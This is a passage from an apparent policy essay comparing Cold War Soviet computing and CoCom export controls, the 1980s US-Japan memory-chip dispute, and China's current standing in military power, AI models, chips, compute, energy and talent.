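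*How IBM Won* (Bodrova and Kalinov, 2025) shows from declassified archives that by 1967 Soviet leaders had accepted that their efforts to speed up computer production had failed and that the gap was growing. Leading scientists proposed alternatives, but the government chose to copy the System/360, a family of computers that the American company IBM had announced in 1964.

The decision to copy IBM's System/360 was sensible. Programs for one System/360 model would run on any other with enough speed and memory, while Soviet computers varied so much that even two machines of the same model might need different software. A successful copy would save years of design work and give Soviet users access to IBM's large library of programs. The CIA's analysts thought the concept sound, although some Soviet experts considered it degrading.

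The Soviet copies of IBM's System/360, called Ryad, were supposed to enter production in 1970, but Soviet factories were not yet mass-producing integrated circuits or the multilayer boards that connect them. According to the CIA, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1969, though some already had licences to make Western-style machines and joined reluctantly. Soviet officials had spoken of building 12,000 to 15,000 modern computers between 1971 and 1975. By August 1973 the programme was at least three years late, and American analysts expected only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. IBM had already replaced the System/360 with a newer family.

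The Soviet economy probably mattered more than the copying of Western technology. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, a military computer scientist, proposed that the armed forces share a computer network with civilian planners. The military rejected the idea, and Kitov lost a senior post and his party membership. Factory managers avoided new methods because any interruption could make them miss production targets. Secrecy kept scientists from learning about one another's work. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a 1987 American study of export controls, suggests that reliance on outdated Western equipment may even have widened the Soviet lag, particularly in computer science.

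These failures fit Ding's diffusion theory well. The Soviet government could put its best people and materials into a rocket or a warhead. But computers become useful only when thousands of offices and factories adopt them, and the Soviet system gave most of those organizations little reason to do so.

### CoCom and the technology embargo

The Soviet Union also had to work around a Western embargo. In November 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to agree on which goods they would not sell to communist countries. It began work in January 1950 and had 15 members by 1953, including Japan. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, and its members may never have written down their original agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979).

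CoCom kept lists of weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use industrial goods, such as computers and jet engines. A government that wanted to sell an embargoed product had to request an exception. Delegates considered requests at weekly meetings in Paris, where any member could block a sale.

The committee seldom rejected requests, turning down 12 of 1,380 in 1974 and 31 of 1,087 in 1977. The United States objected to 30 of those 31, but it also made a large share of the requests, because American companies led the world in computers.

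In the early years, American aid gave Washington considerable power over its allies, because Congress could cut off money to a country that broke the embargo. That power faded as aid fell and Western Europe's trade with the East grew. The dual-use list shrank from 285 items in 1952 to 149 in 1976. CoCom became stricter after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies.

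The embargo cost the United States relatively little. Medzini (2024) calculates in *The Determining Elements of the New Great Power Competition* that trade with each other made up only about 1 percent of American and Soviet trade in the 1970s and 1980s. European companies had more business to lose, and their governments generally wanted looser rules.

A great deal of Western technology leaked to the Soviet Union. In 1981 a Soviet intelligence officer code-named Farewell gave the West records of a huge programme to buy, smuggle and steal it. Between 1976 and 1980 the programme met more than 3,500 requests from Soviet industry for equipment and documents, and about 70 percent of the items it obtained were under Western export controls. The officials who kept these records had reason to exaggerate their success, but other evidence confirms that the smuggling was serious. In 1983 the West German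 dealer Richard Mueller tried to send seven American VAX computers, useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union through front companies. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment, but some of it arrived.

In the most famous leak, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union in the early 1980s with computer-controlled machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The machines cost about $17 million, according to the American diplomat Merton in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*. Some Americans put the damage at $30 billion, but that figure rested mainly on the extreme assumption that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

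Studies give CoCom's export controls only limited credit for the Soviet lag. The National Academies judged in 1987 that Soviet dual-use technology was on average five to ten years behind and not catching up. A 1986 CIA report put the lag in semiconductors at eight to nine years, but called export controls only "possibly" a cause and blamed poor production and management more. Merton found little hard evidence on how well the controls worked. The strongest indirect evidence that they worked may be that Soviet officials lobbied so hard against them.

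The controls also affected Soviet decisions in ways that are hard to classify as success or failure. Cappiello (2010), in *Minding the Gap*, argues that changes in Western restrictions led to changes in Soviet technology policy. According to Leese, when the West relaxed its rules during the détente of the 1970s, Soviet planners bought foreign machines and cut back much of their own computer development. This left them more vulnerable when the controls tightened again. Selling computers may therefore have weakened the Soviet industry as much as refusing to sell them did.

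The case for export controls was strongest for the equipment and knowledge used to make other products. A factory could use a few precision machine tools to improve its output for years, but it could not learn to make millions of chips from a few stolen ones. In 1976, a Pentagon panel recommended that controls focus on manufacturing know-how, and present controls on chipmaking equipment still follow that idea. CoCom closed in 1994, three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

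### Who paid for the technology

The Cold War system worked partly because the US government paid for much of the research. Federal spending on research and development peaked at 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026). Business spent less than 1 percent that year, so the government provided about two-thirds of all R&D funding. In 2024 the government spent 0.63 percent and business 2.54 percent, and the federal share of funding was about 19 percent ($148 billion of $792 billion in 2017 dollars).

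The federal government spends more on research today than it did in 1964, even after adjusting for inflation, but business spending has grown much faster. The federal share is higher when product development is excluded, but that share also fell, from 45 percent in 2010 to 34 percent in 2022, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics.

Perry had already noticed in 1997 that much of the advanced technology the Pentagon wanted was coming from the commercial market, whereas the Pentagon had produced what it needed for the first cruise missiles itself. In 1962 a chipmaker could hardly do without military customers, but a company that earns most of its money from civilians can turn down a military contract. It may also lose a great deal when its government bans sales to a rival country.

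## How did the technology contest with Japan differ from one with a military enemy?

In the 1980s the United States lost its lead in memory chips to Japan, a country it had promised by treaty to defend. The two governments quarrelled over chips for a decade, and many American officials called the loss a threat to national security. The alliance continued throughout, and the American bases stayed in Japan.

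### How Japan took the memory market

The quarrel centred on DRAMs (dynamic random-access memories), the chips that hold the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAM is almost interchangeable with another's, so buyers choose on price and reliability. A new generation with four times the capacity arrived roughly every three years, and a company that was six months late could miss most of the profit.

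The DRAM shares in the table come from *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996), and the other figures come from the Defense Science Board (1987), a panel that advises the Pentagon.

| Share of world market | US, at start | US, 1986 | Japan, at start | Japan, 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMs, from 1978 | 70% | 20% | under 30% | 75% |
| Chips sold on the open market, from 1975 | nearly 60% | under 45% | 20% | just over 45% |
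| All chips, including those companies made for their own products, from 1975 | 67% | 50% | 25% | 39% |

The last row looks better for the United States mainly because of IBM, which was then the world's largest chip producer and used its chips in its own computers.

Japanese chipmakers put about 35 percent of their sales into factories and equipment, compared with about 20 percent for their American competitors. Most belonged to large electronics companies with close ties to banks, so they could keep building during a recession. American companies cut back in bad years to protect their profits, and by the end of 1985 only Texas Instruments and Micron still made DRAMs for sale to others. Many in the American industry blamed dumping, or selling abroad below the home price or the cost of production. The Defense Science Board thought some dumping had probably occurred but did not consider it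 the main cause.

### The Pentagon advisers' warning

The board's task force on chips began by noting that the offset strategy's weapons relied on chips. Companies stayed good at making chips by making huge quantities of them, and only commercial customers would buy that many. The US military bought less than 10 percent of the industry's output, so its orders could no longer support chipmakers as they had in 1962. The task force concluded that if American companies kept losing the commercial market, American forces would depend on foreign technology within ten years.

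That dependence was still small in 1987. Only about 3 percent of the chip types in ten Air Force space systems came from abroad. But a few missing parts could delay a whole weapon. One air-to-air missile had 16 foreign components, and without them production would have stopped for up to 18 months. All the memory in Cray supercomputers, which American intelligence agencies used, was Japanese.

The task force called Japan "a strong and essential ally". It worried that Japanese companies would keep their newest chips for their own computers and sell Americans the previous generation. The risk it considered "even more critical" was that the industry might move to places where the Soviet Union, about five years behind in chip production, could easily get the technology.

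The weakest step in the argument was the prediction that processors and other advanced chips would move abroad as memory chips had. American companies kept their lead in processors, and the industry recovered without winning back most of the memory market.

### The 1986 chip agreement

In 1985 American chipmakers complained to their government about dumping and about how few chips they could sell in Japan. The Commerce Department then opened a dumping case of its own. Some of the evidence was weak. The department compared U.S. prices with its own estimate of a fair price, which included a profit of at least 8 percent. For one type of memory chip, the only Japanese company with verifiable figures had earned more than that in early 1985, according to Irwin, a critic of the trade agreement that followed. He had worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers, where economists doubted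 the industry's case.

Under the September 1986 agreement, Japanese companies reported their costs, and every quarter the Commerce Department set a minimum American price for each company's chips. In a secret letter, Japan also recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Washington treated this as a promise, but Tokyo denied making one.

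Within weeks the American price of a common memory chip had almost doubled. Chips stayed cheap in Asia, and smugglers reportedly drove them across the border from Canada and Mexico, about 25,000 to a car. The CIA lured a Japanese company's sales agents in Hong Kong into deals below the minimum price. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools, the first retaliation of this kind against Japan since the Second World War.

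Japan's trade ministry had no good way to raise prices except to make companies produce less, so the United States had in effect asked Japan to organize a cartel. The price of the same chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 two years later, though strong demand for computers also contributed. Market analysts estimated that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion in 1988 on one newer type of memory chip alone. Texas Instruments and Micron also did well, but no American company that had left the DRAM market came back.

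*The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concluded that the price floor hurt American industry more than Japanese industry. The floor did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign competitors. American computer companies organized against the minimum prices, and the two governments dropped them in 1991. The market-share target worked better. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5 percent in mid-1986 to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, probably in part because the trade ministry pressed Japanese companies to buy foreign chips.

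### SEMATECH

The Defense Science Board wanted the Pentagon to spend about $200 million a year on a joint institute for chip manufacturing. McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, agreed that dependence was dangerous but thought the Pentagon was the wrong body to rescue a commercial industry. The government chose a smaller version. In 1987 fourteen American companies set up SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and the Pentagon paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. SEMATECH admitted only American-owned companies and turned away Japan's NEC, even though it had a factory in the United States.

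SEMATECH first worked on production methods that all its members could use. It soon shifted to working with the American companies that made chipmaking machines, whose share of the world market had fallen from over 90 percent in the early 1970s to under 50 percent in 1986. By 1991 more than half of the budget went to projects with these suppliers. Micron and LSI Logic left the following year, complaining that the consortium had strayed from its original purpose.

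Economists still disagree about what the money achieved. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared SEMATECH's members with other American chip companies and estimated that SEMATECH led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. They took this as a sign that members had stopped duplicating one another's work. Such a saving would benefit the companies, but it would also give them a reason to pay for SEMATECH without a subsidy.

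Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, could not reproduce many of these results and found that some firms in the sample did not make chips. Using data on more companies and years, they still found signs of lower research spending, but the estimates were too uncertain to support firm conclusions. They also argued that lower spending would not show whether the subsidy was justified. The best evidence in SEMATECH's favour is that its members increased their own contributions after federal funding ended in 1996. They evidently thought it was worth the money, but that does not show whether American taxpayers got a good return.

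### Fairchild and the FSX fighter

In October 1986 the Japanese computer company Fujitsu offered about $200 million for 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Silicon Valley pioneer. Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige called the sale a threat to national security, though Fairchild already belonged to Schlumberger, a French oil-services company. The companies dropped the deal in March 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Deal to Sell Fairchild Semiconductor to Fujitsu Canceled* (1987), no agency had ruled against the sale, and Schlumberger blamed the political controversy for the deal's collapse.

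Fairchild's president, Donald Brooks, told Tech Monitor that competitors had kept stirring up the defence argument. He said the Treasury supported the sale and the defence secretary was neutral. National Semiconductor, an American competitor, then bought Fairchild for $122 million.

The affair helped produce the Exon-Florio provision of 1988, which lets the president block a foreign purchase of an American business. The president must find credible evidence that the buyer might threaten national security, according to a statement at the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. The first buyer that a president blocked under the law was a state-owned Chinese aerospace company, which Bush ordered in 1990 to sell an aircraft-parts maker in Seattle.

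The quarrel over the FSX fighter was about how much technology to share with an ally. Japan had wanted to design its own aircraft, but under American pressure it agreed in 1987 to develop a version of the American F-16 with General Dynamics. The Pentagon and the State Department liked the plan because it would strengthen an allied air force. Many members of Congress and some officials in the Commerce Department feared that Japanese companies would use what they learned to build airliners and compete with Boeing.

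President Bush reopened the deal in 1989. The new terms gave American companies about 40 percent of the production work and withheld important flight-control software. Congress passed a resolution to impose stricter conditions, but Bush vetoed it, and the Senate fell one vote short of overriding the veto. Japanese engineers wrote their own flight-control software, and the aircraft entered service in 2000 as the F-2. It cost several times as much as an F-16, and Japan bought fewer than 100. Japan has not become a serious competitor to Boeing.

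### Toshiba and Kongsberg

American politicians reacted even more angrily when they learned that Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had broken CoCom's rules by selling machine tools to the Soviet Union. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* explains that a Soviet trade organization with links to the KGB arranged the purchase. Toshiba Machine supplied the milling machines and Kongsberg the computer controls. The machines could move a cutting tool in up to nine directions, which let them carve smoother, quieter propeller blades. American submarines and listening posts tracked Soviet submarines mainly by their noise.

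An inquiry that Toshiba commissioned found that machine tools had been disguised and records burned, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. In the summer of 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The parent company's chairman and president resigned, although the company said it had known nothing about the sale. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two executives of supplying parts and software for the machines. Prosecutors could not charge them with selling the machines because the three-year time limit had passed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*.

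The military damage was probably smaller than the anger suggested. Soviet submarines began getting quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Norwegian police found that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerized milling devices between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police also suspected companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain, the newspaper reported in *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*.

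In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine for three years and stopped the US government from buying Toshiba products. It had considered harsher penalties, but American companies that needed Toshiba's chips and other parts lobbied against them. A government paper released by the CIA (1987) noted that Japan and Norway had tightened their export laws. The United States could expect this of an ally, but it had no such influence over the Soviet buyers.

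### Why the contest eased

The minimum prices of 1986 encouraged new competitors in South Korea. The agreement did not cover Samsung, Goldstar or Hyundai, and higher world prices made it easier for them to enter the market. Samsung kept building factories during downturns, as Japanese companies had done a decade earlier, and by 1993 it was the world's largest memory maker. By then Micron had filed a dumping complaint against the Korean companies. The Commerce Department first put Samsung's dumping margin at 87 percent, then, with better data, at less than 1 percent.

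American companies moved to chips that depended more on design. Intel gave up DRAMs in 1985 to concentrate on processors, and the spread of personal computers made it the largest chip company in the world by 1992. In Taiwan, TSMC opened in 1987 to manufacture chips for other companies. An American start-up could now sell its own chip without building a factory, as Nvidia later did. (Brooks, the former head of Fairchild, became TSMC's president in 1991.)

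Japan's economy also slumped. Share prices in Tokyo fell by about 60 percent between the end of 1989 and August 1992, and the electronics companies had less money for new factories. Japan's share of world chip sales dropped from about half in 1988 to about a tenth by 2019. It is hard to say how much American policy contributed to this decline. The agreement probably opened the Japanese market somewhat, but it also made Japanese memory companies richer for a few years.

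### What the alliance changed

When American companies lost the memory market, their income fell and some of their workers lost their jobs. The US military also became more dependent on foreign suppliers, as the Defense Science Board had predicted. But those suppliers were in Japan, an ally that spent about 1 percent of its GDP on defence and relied on American nuclear weapons for protection. In 1983 Japan made an exception to its ban on arms exports so that it could share military technology with the United States. Better Japanese chips therefore went into American missiles and supercomputers, and Japan's lead did not strengthen any opponent's forces.

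The alliance also limited what Washington was willing to do. In January 1985 most of Reagan's economic officials supported a demand that Japan set targets for importing manufactured goods. The secretaries of state and defence stopped it by reminding the president of wider American interests in Japan. When Washington did act, it wanted Japan to buy more American chips, whereas it used CoCom to keep advanced chips away from the Soviet Union.

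In *The Japan That Can Say No* (1989), the politician Shintaro Ishihara argued that Japan could upset the military balance by selling its chips to the Soviet Union instead of the United States. No Japanese government tried this, and doing so would have put American protection of Japan at risk. Still, the United States could safely depend on Japan only as long as the alliance lasted.

The comparison has limits. Although Japan was an ally, about two-thirds of Americans in a 1989 Business Week poll considered its economy a greater threat than the Soviet military. The contest also ended well for the United States partly by luck, since few people in 1985 foresaw how valuable processors would become.

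Memory chips, like dreadnoughts, did not help to design their successors, so a lead in memory was easier to overtake than a lead in self-improving AI might be. Samsung began making DRAM memory chips in 1983, years behind its Japanese competitors, and overtook all of them within a decade.

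## How does China compare as a rival, and how close is it in AI?

China combines strengths that the United States earlier faced in two separate countries. Like the Soviet Union, it has nuclear weapons and plans for a possible war with the United States. Like Japan around 1990, it makes some of the world's best civilian technology and sells a great deal of it to Americans. The table compares the three countries, using rounded economic figures. The purchasing-power figures adjust for price differences between countries.

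| | Soviet Union at its peak | Japan around 1990 | China now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy relative to the US, at market exchange rates | No meaningful figure, because the rouble was not freely convertible | Just over 50% | A little under 65% |
| Economy relative to the US, at purchasing power | About 45%, or more by the CIA's estimates | About 40% | About 130% |
| Civilian technology | Five to ten years behind | Ahead in memory chips and much consumer electronics | Ahead in batteries, solar panels and small drones, behind in advanced chips |
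| Military reach | Global | Home islands and nearby sea lanes | Global in nuclear, space and cyber forces, mainly regional in the rest |
| Share of US goods trade | About 1% | About 15% | About 11% in 2024, less since the tariffs of 2025 |
| Alliances | Warsaw Pact | Ally of the United States | Defence treaty with North Korea, partnership with Russia |

The Soviet Union spent perhaps 15 percent of its output on its armed forces to keep up with the United States, whose economy was about twice as large. China spends around 2 percent by most outside estimates, so its leaders could choose to spend much more. Converting China's spending to dollars by purchasing power better measures what it can get from its own shipyards and missile factories, which pay Chinese wages. Market exchange rates matter more when it buys foreign machines.

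China may already be spending more on weapons than the United States. According to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*, the Long Term Strategy Group, a defence consultancy in Washington, estimates that China spent $158 billion on military procurement in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon. Such estimates are uncertain because China's published budget leaves out part of its defence spending. The United States still has the ships and aircraft it bought over several decades.

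### Is China a global military competitor?

China can already contest American forces in space, cyberspace and nuclear arms, but not yet in many regions of the world.

The fullest recent official account is the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress that mostly covers events in 2024. The department says China's military currently focuses on the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan to the Malay Peninsula and includes Taiwan. It thinks Chinese strikes would probably be effective up to 1,500–2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800–3,700 kilometres) from the mainland, far enough to reach American bases in Japan and on Guam. Noury (2025) notes in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says* that Xi has told the armed forces to be ready by 2027 to seize Taiwan. This does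 not mean that he has chosen a date for a war.

China's conventional forces are thin farther from home. It has a base in Djibouti and the use of a facility at Ream in Cambodia, which is now operational, according to Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*. The Soviet Union, by contrast, had forces in the middle of Germany and used bases from Cuba to Vietnam. China's navy has three aircraft carriers and aims to have nine by 2035, while the United States has 11 today. One Chinese conventional weapon does reach much farther. The Pentagon found that China has fielded a conventionally armed version of the DF-27 missile with a range of 5,000–8,000 kilometres (Erickson, 2025), which could hit targets in Alaska.

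China's nuclear forces can reach the whole United States. In September 2024 China fired an unarmed missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first test over the open ocean since 1980. The Department of War put China's stockpile in the low 600s of warheads through 2024 and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) independently estimated about 600. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, and the Soviet Union had about 40,000 at its peak.

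American officials underestimated how fast China's nuclear stockpile would grow. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that it held in the low 200s of warheads and expected that number to double within a decade. The stockpile passed the doubled figure within a few years, although part of the increase may reflect a low starting estimate, since independent analysts already counted more than 300 warheads in 2020.

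China may also be changing how it would use its nuclear weapons. It has probably loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch quickly. Its satellites can reportedly detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. China could then fire back before the first warhead landed. That makes a surprise attack on China less tempting, but it could also make a false alarm far more dangerous.

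China can act against the United States in space and cyberspace without overseas bases. It has more than 500 satellites capable of surveillance and reconnaissance, which help it find American ships across the Pacific. It also has missiles that can destroy satellites in low orbit, and lasers and jammers that can interfere with them. In the Volt Typhoon operation, Chinese hackers gained access to American infrastructure that they could disrupt in a crisis. The Department of War gives a modest example of what China could do, in which a gas pipeline is out of action for days or weeks.

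Nobody knows how well these forces would fight. China's last large war was with Vietnam in 1979. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) takes its title from Chinese officers' phrase for the bad habits of a military that has not fought for decades. Corruption is another weakness. Of the 42 military members chosen for the Communist Party's Central Committee in 2022, eight had lost their seats or come under investigation by the time of the Pentagon's report. The Pentagon links corrupt procurement to faulty lids on missile silos and possibly to the sinking of a new submarine at its pier. Even so, *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes disruption and progress happening together. Removing corrupt officers could leave a better force in the long run.

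The Pentagon has an interest in describing a strong opponent, as it did in the 1950s. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the department's latest report is shorter than earlier ones because it concentrates on new information. A subject's absence therefore does not mean that nothing is happening there. The department does include one less alarming judgement, that the Chinese military still regards itself as weaker than the American one.

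China could win a war over Taiwan despite its lack of global reach, because it would fight near its own airfields and factories, while many American forces would have to cross the Pacific. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that the United States has used up so many weapons that it can no longer deter an attack on the island. However, *Out of Ammo* aims to persuade Washington to buy more weapons, and munitions are only one of the things Chinese leaders would weigh.

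### The gap in AI models

China is closest to the United States in AI models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind the best models that American companies sell access to without releasing the weights.

Raschka used an index that puts models from different years on one scale to find when a closed model first reached Kimi's score of 337. The leader by December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 93 days before Raschka's measurement, but only 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release, so it partly depends on the measurement date.

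The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. China therefore leads the United States by about three months in models that anyone can download.

Other methods give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

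The lag is longer still in cybersecurity, the field with the most direct military use. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) uses a special version of Epoch AI's index, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. GLM-5.2 performed like an American model from February on narrow tasks, and like one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. That is a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's earlier tests. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

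Some members of Congress think the gap has nearly closed. In a November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee wrote that Chinese models could no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which its developer had judged too dangerous to release widely five months earlier. That five-month gap is only slightly shorter than six months and falls within AISI's range. The more worrying difference is that Zhipu published its model's weights, so a user can remove the safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

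These figures compare China with the United States only indirectly. They compare open-weight models with closed models that are on sale, because most of the best Chinese models are open-weight and most of the best American ones are closed. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese laboratories may too. The results also depend on which tests are used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different periods, because every benchmark reflects what its designers found difficult at the time.

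The chairmen also argue that much of China's progress comes from distillation, training one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. If they are right, Chinese developers would do less well on their own than the three-month lag suggests. How a model got its abilities may not matter to a buyer or a hacker, but it matters more for predicting who could take the lead, because a company cannot copy a model that does not exist yet.

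### The gap in data centres and chips

The gap is much larger in data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in China. It estimates that the site's working AI chips equal about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute.

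Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it. They counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which shows roughly how much electricity the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI equipment. Some of the equipment appeared to be running, because the images showed water vapour above a cooling tower and the coloured fringes that moving objects leave, in this case around fan blades. They used sales data to infer which Huawei chips were probably inside. Only three of the buildings seemed to be working, with about 113,000 chips.

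The 90 percent range for the result is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Comparing two sites cannot give the national totals, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips that they rent, buy under licence or smuggle. But Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data-centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

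China's shortage of compute starts with chip production. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimated in September that Huawei would make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei would produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia.

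Somala and Bye also count the Ascend 950 as only half as powerful as the four-year-old H100, yet Cottier and Bye rate an older Huawei chip higher, at 0.76. One likely reason is that Huawei is designing its newer chips for less precise arithmetic, which modern AI models can often use, so a comparison based on more precise arithmetic understates their power. The exact ratio is debatable, but no reasonable conversion would eliminate a 25-fold gap.

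Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot pack transistors as tightly as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. To do so, it would need advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. Export controls keep the best ones out of China, and Chinese versions are unlikely to be ready before 2030. Huawei is trying to compensate by making its chips larger and connecting thousands of them in one system. But larger chips have more defects, and chips far apart in a huge system exchange data more slowly than neighbouring ones.

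### Energy, talent and adoption

China has a clear advantage in electricity. It generates more than twice as much as the United States, and in 2024 it added more than 350 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity. Yew and Wen (2026) suggest in *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* that this growth could help China narrow the AI gap. Plentiful power lets Huawei use chips whose inefficiency would be a serious problem where grid connections are scarce. But power cannot replace missing chips, and for now China is shorter of chips than of power.

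The two countries are closer in talent. MacroPolo, an American think tank, traced leading researchers who presented papers in 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. About 47 percent had earned their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States. Many of the Chinese graduates had then left, so 42 percent of the whole group worked in the United States, down from 59 percent three years earlier, and 28 percent worked in China. These figures are old for a fast-moving field, but they suggest that China trains enough people to compete and that American strength depends on attracting foreigners.

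Adoption is the hardest layer to compare, because no agreed measure covers a whole economy. China is very strong in factory automation, having installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 34,000. Many of those robots repeat fixed movements and use little AI, so the figures are better evidence of China's ability to spread new machinery than of its use of advanced models. American companies are stronger in cloud computing and office software, through which many firms get their AI.

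Chinese models are also spreading inside the United States. As part of an investigation into their use, the House committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that American businesses chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to modify and nearly as good as the leading American ones. This success resembles Japan's in the 1980s, except that customers can keep using a Chinese model they have downloaded even if relations with China collapse.

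### Why the layers give different answers

China can be three months behind in models and four years behind in chips because a follower needs much less compute than a leader. The first company to reach a new level has to use compute on experiments that fail. Later companies can read published research, use more efficient methods and train on the leader's outputs. A Chinese laboratory can also put most of its scarce chips into one important model, and that model's test scores will not show how many other projects the laboratory gave up.

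A lack of compute has a larger effect after training. The same chips are needed to answer customers' questions and to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the compute can run roughly ten times as many agents. That difference matters more as agents take over programming and research. The chip and data-centre estimates are therefore a better guide than the three-month lag to how much work China can get from its models, though the lag is the best guide to the quality of a single Chinese model.

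### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders talk mostly about using AI. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top leadership, that AI development should be oriented toward applications. That August the State Council published its AI Plus plan, which called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The House committees also quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". These aims fit Ding's diffusion theory better than they fit a race to build the most powerful model.

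Several Chinese companies say they are working toward more advanced AI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described the company's goal as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Alibaba had already promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The House committees say that state investment funds, state shareholders and subsidized compute help leading developers through heavy losses.

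The physical evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence is weak. A crash programme would probably need a very large data centre, and Cottier and Bye did not find one in the main regions they searched. Chinese developers also publish the weights of their best models, which would be strange if the government expected those models to decide the balance of power. This could change. The committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which suggests it may have begun to treat them as strategic secrets.

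The lack of a visible race may reflect a shortage of chips as much as a choice. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different direction to both the limits on the industry and government policy. If policy is the main cause, China might keep concentrating on applications even with plenty of compute, but if scarcity is the main cause, more chips could make Chinese companies behave much like American ones. China's present behaviour cannot show which cause matters more, because no Chinese developer has had as much compute as the leading American laboratories.

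### Rare earths, chips and Taiwan

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could have stopped trading with each other with little economic harm. Today, the United States and China each depend on things that only the other, or a vulnerable third place, can supply in large quantities.

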